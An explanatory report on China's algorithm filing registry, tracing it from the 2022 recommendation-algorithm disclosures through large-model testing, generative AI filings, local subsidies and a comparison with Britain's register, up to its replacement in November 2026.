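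Regulators could already inspect a service whether or not the company had filed, so the registry added less than it might seem. The filings helped regulators decide where to look and gave them a statement to hold the company to.

Such a statement becomes less useful as the software changes. Xu asked what would happen after registration and how often companies would have to update their filings, since algorithms change constantly. Companies must report changes only to the filed information, so Douyin could replace its whole prediction model and still truthfully say that it recommends videos based on clicks and viewing time. The form did have a field for the version number, but if every new version counted as a change, large platforms would have to report almost continuously. Otherwise, the CAC could be relying on a description of software no longer in use.

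### Who could judge the algorithms

The value of the unpublished material also depended on whether officials could understand it. Sheehan and Du suspected that the CAC lacked the technical staff to do so. They cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their system to CAC officials.

This is weak evidence about a whole agency, because it concerns a single meeting and engineers simplify for most audiences, including their own managers. But it is consistent with the form's short answers and menus, which someone without technical training could process.

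More expertise would have solved only part of the problem. Sheehan and Du point out that even developers struggle to explain individual decisions by deep-learning systems. A regulator can partly get around this by testing what a service does. An inspector can check whether Douyin's off switch works, or whether approved news appears on a front page, without knowing anything about the model. But the inspector would need data on many users, and a method for comparing them, to find out whether a recruitment site ranks women below equally qualified men.

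Sheehan and Du compared the filings with model cards, short documents that developers publish about a machine-learning model. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto had proposed model cards as a step towards making the technology more democratic. Companies write both the filings and the cards themselves, and many cards cover some of the same subjects as the filings, such as the model's design, uses, training data and any sensitive information it relies on.

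Model cards emphasise performance, while the Chinese filings emphasise security. Model cards address bias by comparing a model's results for different demographic groups, and both experts and ordinary readers can use them. The CAC and the public receive separate versions of the Chinese filings. The public version includes no test results, and the system does not invite citizens to assess bias. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry reinforced the Communist Party's position as the final judge of what counts as a risk.

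A developer can decline to publish a model card or can choose flattering tests for it, whereas the Chinese duty to file applied to every company that met the legal criteria. But a job applicant on Liepin who read the August list would learn only that the algorithm matched candidates with jobs. A good model card would have shown whether it did so equally well for older and younger applicants.

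## What the registry became, 2023 to November 2026

Only two of the 30 algorithms on the August 2022 list belonged to the category "generation and synthesis". By November 2025 the registry had 5,822 entries, and about 87 per cent of them were for generating content, according to Pi and colleagues. Two new regulations had brought these algorithms into the registry.

The first took effect on 10 January 2023. It covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using software to create or alter text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes. According to Sheehan, providers must watermark such content and make sure it does not violate people's rights over their likeness or harm the "nation's image". Companies must file whether they serve the public or supply the technology to other businesses, so Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for its business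 products.

The second regulation, on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to chatbots, image generators and similar services for the public, and requires their output to reflect "core socialist values". It refers companies to the 2022 provisions for filing and repeats the duty to carry out a security assessment. Judging by the text alone, a chatbot would go through the same procedure as a news feed.

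In practice, the CAC set up a second and much stricter procedure. Between April and June 2024, ChinaTalk interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through both procedures. They described the original algorithm filing as fairly easy and largely a formality. In the second, which they called large-model filing, officials test the model before the public can use it. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of the lawyers said.

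### How officials test a model

The Guangzhou city government's guide sets out the large-model filing in steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives a form.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares the documents. These include its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office accounts for testing the model. One account has the company's content moderation switched on, and another has it switched off.
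4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and submits them again.
5. The CAC in Beijing carries out its own document and technical review. If the model passes, the CAC issues a number. If it fails, the company has to file again.

With the two accounts, officials can tell what the model itself produces from what a filter removes afterwards. There is no official description of what they test for, but everyone ChinaTalk spoke to expected content control to be central. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests to organisations they did not name.

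ChinaTalk's sources disagreed about whether companies start the procedure themselves and whether provincial offices run their own tests. Both happen in Guangzhou, at least. Filing typically takes two to five months, according to Qian's *China’s AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 generative AI filings.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can use a lighter process, called registration, with a local CAC office. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company does not have to submit a security assessment report but must still provide test accounts and pass a review. The numbers of filings and registrations have both grown quickly.

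| Date | Services with a large-model filing | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2024 figure comes from ChinaTalk, and the 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest figures are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

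### Registration or licence?

The two procedures explain much of a dispute between two scholars whom ChinaTalk quoted side by side. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

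Zhang and Sheehan were both writing about generative AI, but Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing and Sheehan's fits the large-model filing. For public chatbots, the evidence favours Sheehan. Zhang's account is more accurate for AI products sold to businesses, many of which needed only the algorithm filing. But the boundary was unclear, since some people in the industry told ChinaTalk that officials had extended the tests to products meant only for business users.

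It is hard to tell how often officials keep a model off the market, because they publish only successful filings and a company that fails can adjust its model and try again indefinitely. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. Officials had not necessarily blocked the rest, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them.

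News coverage often treats the large-model filing as a licence. On 15 July 2026 the CAC added Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, to its list of filed services that run on phones, as Beijing News (新京报) reported in *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). The CAC called this only a filing, while the headline of Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) called it approval. That description is fair, because officials can hold back a service until it passes their tests.

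Pi and colleagues go further and call the Chinese system as a whole "pre-market approval". They write that operating without a filing number is illegal. For recommendation algorithms, this conflicts with Article 24 of the 2022 provisions, under which companies file after launch. A new video app could lawfully run without a number for up to 40 working days, counting both the company's and the CAC's deadlines. Their own comparison of the two procedures also undercuts the label, since they describe the algorithm filing as a "procedural check" and only the large-model filing as a substantive review. They add that the face-to-face part of that review has no explicit legal basis.

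Their evidence on app stores is stronger. Some stores now require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app, so a developer that depends on those stores has to file before launch, even though Article 24 allows it to file afterwards. The number has become a condition of entry to the market, but it doesn't amount to approval of the algorithm, since officials can refuse an ordinary filing only if the paperwork is incomplete.

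Chinese lawyers also disagree about the legal nature of algorithm filing, and Liu Tianlong writes that this dispute has held back its implementation. He wants the law to treat filing as an "administrative fact", a term for official acts that do not in themselves grant or remove rights. That term would suit algorithm filing, but not a procedure that decides whether a company can release a chatbot to the public.

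### What the self-assessment reports cover

In 2022 Sheehan and Du could only guess what companies had to write in their unpublished self-assessment reports. Pi and colleagues have since examined the CAC's templates. There are seven, because the CAC split two of the five legal categories, separating search from filtering and generative services for the public from generative technology for businesses. All seven require sections on reducing risk and protecting users' rights. The other required sections depend on the type of algorithm.

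| Type of algorithm | Additional sections |
|---|---|
| Personalised push, search, ranking | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Content governance |
| Dispatch | Evaluation of decisions, model security |
| Generative technology for businesses | Model security, data security |
| Generative services for the public | Content governance, model security, data security |

Five of the seven templates have a section on content, as Sheehan and Du had expected. But the templates also reflect other concerns. Couriers can benefit if a company seriously evaluates its dispatch algorithm's decisions, and users can benefit from a more varied feed.

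The templates have some odd gaps. Only the dispatch template requires an evaluation of decisions, so a recruitment site such as Liepin, which filed its matching algorithm as personalised push, does not have to include one. Only generative AI has a separate section on data security, even though video feeds rely on detailed records of what people watch. The section on users' rights may cover some of the same material.

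Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe how regulators verify filings or whether regulators have the capacity to do so. The doubts Sheehan and Du raised in 2022 about the CAC's technical staff therefore remain unresolved. One lawyer told ChinaTalk that the agency was struggling to keep up with large-model filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models.

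### What 5,822 entries reveal

In a study presented at a conference in June 2026, Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese and British registers by aims, legal basis, scope, required information and publication. They read 17 official Chinese documents, including regulations, explanatory notes and templates, and analysed the entries that each country had published. They argue that critics judge registers too narrowly, by how much the public learns from them. They say registers also give a view of a whole industry, support oversight, and provide a structure that regulators can reuse for new technologies.

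The Chinese registry has served the last of these. The CAC extended it from news feeds to deepfakes and chatbots, and in 2025 added labelling requirements for AI-generated content. In December 2025 it proposed rules for AI services that imitate human companions, which would also require filing. Its list for September and October 2026 includes one such service.

The registry also gives a real view of the industry, though it is easy to misread. The 5,822 entries came from 3,787 companies and other organisations, and 76 per cent of these organisations had only one entry. Generative services for users made up 67.3 per cent of entries, and generative technology for businesses another 20 per cent. The remaining entries, roughly 740, were for the feeds, search engines, rankings, filters and dispatch systems that the registry originally covered.

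Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an outside analysis of such data, counted 3,739 generative tools as of April 2025, including 222 for education, 203 for health and only 11 for agriculture. About 22 per cent belonged to organisations with ties to the state. An AI model sorted the tools into sectors and the analyst checked a sample of 500, so the sector figures are approximate.

Company rankings depend on how analysts count entries. Pi and colleagues put Tencent first, with 33 entries, followed by ByteDance with 23. Alibaba is not in their top five, while Trivium China puts it first with 66. The main reason is probably that Trivium China grouped subsidiaries with their parent company, and Alibaba files through many subsidiaries, as it already did in August 2022.

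Neither method measures technical strength. DeepSeek, whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had only two entries in one count and three in the other. Qian found that a filing usually covers a whole family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry. Only a few developers refiled after updating their models, and those filings date from 2022 and 2023. This largely answers Kevin Xu's 2022 question about how often companies would update their filings. The registry can show that a company offers a chatbot, but usually not which version people are using.

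#### Paid to file

Local governments have also given companies a financial reason to file. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. According to Qian, dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about US$71,500 to US$715,000) per filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Many local governments cite the number of models filed in their area as a sign of innovation.

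These payments make the totals a poor measure of technical progress, since the reward for a modest chatbot can exceed the cost of adapting an existing model. Their effect on where companies file is less clear. Five wealthy areas (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for over 80 per cent of the models in Qian's data. But filing was already concentrated in August 2022, when 28 of the 30 filing numbers carried codes for four of those areas. Subsidies may have added filings in places where technology companies were already based.

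### A British comparison

According to Pi and colleagues, the public could see little more about each algorithm in 2025 than in 2022. The disclosure was still a short summary in a downloadable file.

Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, is almost the opposite of China's. It covers tools used by public bodies and has been mandatory for central government since February 2024. It had only about 80 records by 2025, but they describe a tool's data, model, human review and risks, and anyone can search them online. Liepin's entry in the Chinese registry names no factors, whereas the British record for a police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse lists 46 risk factors.

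The British system has no outside checks or penalties, and as a result the same police record was left incomplete and out of date. In it, the police promised an impact assessment before the tool came into use, but by 2025 they had not added one. The tool had meanwhile been put on hold, which readers could learn only from other sources.

The comparison is limited because a government can publish details of its own tools without exposing a company's business secrets. Pi and colleagues found no European register of private companies' AI systems. The Chinese registry discloses less about each algorithm than the British one, but it covers commercial services that the British one leaves out.

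### Douyin explains more

The fullest public account of a Chinese recommendation algorithm came from outside the registry. In late November 2024 officials began a three-month campaign against problems with platform algorithms. Douyin responded in January 2025 with ten transparency measures, according to Global Times' *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025). On 30 March it opened a website explaining its algorithm. EqualOcean's *TikTok Reveals Algorithm Principles for the First Time* (2025), which calls Douyin "TikTok", the name of its sister app, overstates how new this was. ByteDance had explained the basic principles in 2018, and Douyin's 2022 public statement had described how the software predicts users' behavior.

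Douyin later added an interactive demonstration, described in Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序*. It goes well beyond the 2022 statement, which mentioned only a "deep-learning model" and a pool of candidates. The demonstration follows a video through these stages:

- To find candidates, a "two-tower" model turns the user and each video into lists of numbers and calculates how well they match.
- An "interest clock" adjusts the choice to the time of day, since people may want different videos in the morning and at night.
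- A ranking model called Wide & Deep scores the remaining videos. Models of this type combine patterns memorised from past behaviour with a neural network that can handle unfamiliar combinations.
- A random element adds variety. Visitors can move a slider to see the list become more or less mixed.

The slider makes the "interest exploration" in the 2022 statement much easier to understand by showing visitors what more randomness would do. But the demonstration uses an invented user, so it doesn't reveal the real feed's settings, including how much randomness Douyin applies.

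Other platforms made changes that affected people more directly. Meituan promised to disclose how it assigns orders and to phase out deductions from couriers' pay for late deliveries by the end of 2025, according to Wang Xiaowei (王小伟) in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (2025). Weibo announced explanatory labels for its trending topics. In response to official pressure over "information bubbles", Douyin had added a feature for assessing content preferences by May 2025, according to Dou in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (2025).

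Sheehan and Du predicted that officials would use the registry as a basis for further demands. Officials did demand more, but the published accounts of the campaign do not show that they relied on the filings. Public anger about addictive feeds and overworked couriers would have been enough reason for the demands. China's June 2026 rules protecting algorithms as trade secrets give companies another argument for keeping detail out of their public statements.

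### The registry closes

On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the algorithm registry with a combined filing system for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services. The CAC said in its notice that the new system would make it easier for companies to file and for the public to look up filings online. The old registry and the separate blockchain system stopped operating the same day.

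The technology site IT Home (IT之家) found that visitors could search the new system by organisation, filing name or filing number. This removes one of the main obstacles Pi and colleagues had described, but it does not add detail to the entries.

The two procedures remain separate even though they share a website. On 20 November the CAC was still directing generative AI providers to its local offices for filing or registration.

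It is unclear whether the public can still read the statements that Douyin, Weibo and other companies filed in 2022. The CAC's notice does not mention them. The new system uses the old registry's web address, so the links that companies must display beside their filing numbers may still work, but only if the CAC moved the old pages to the new system.
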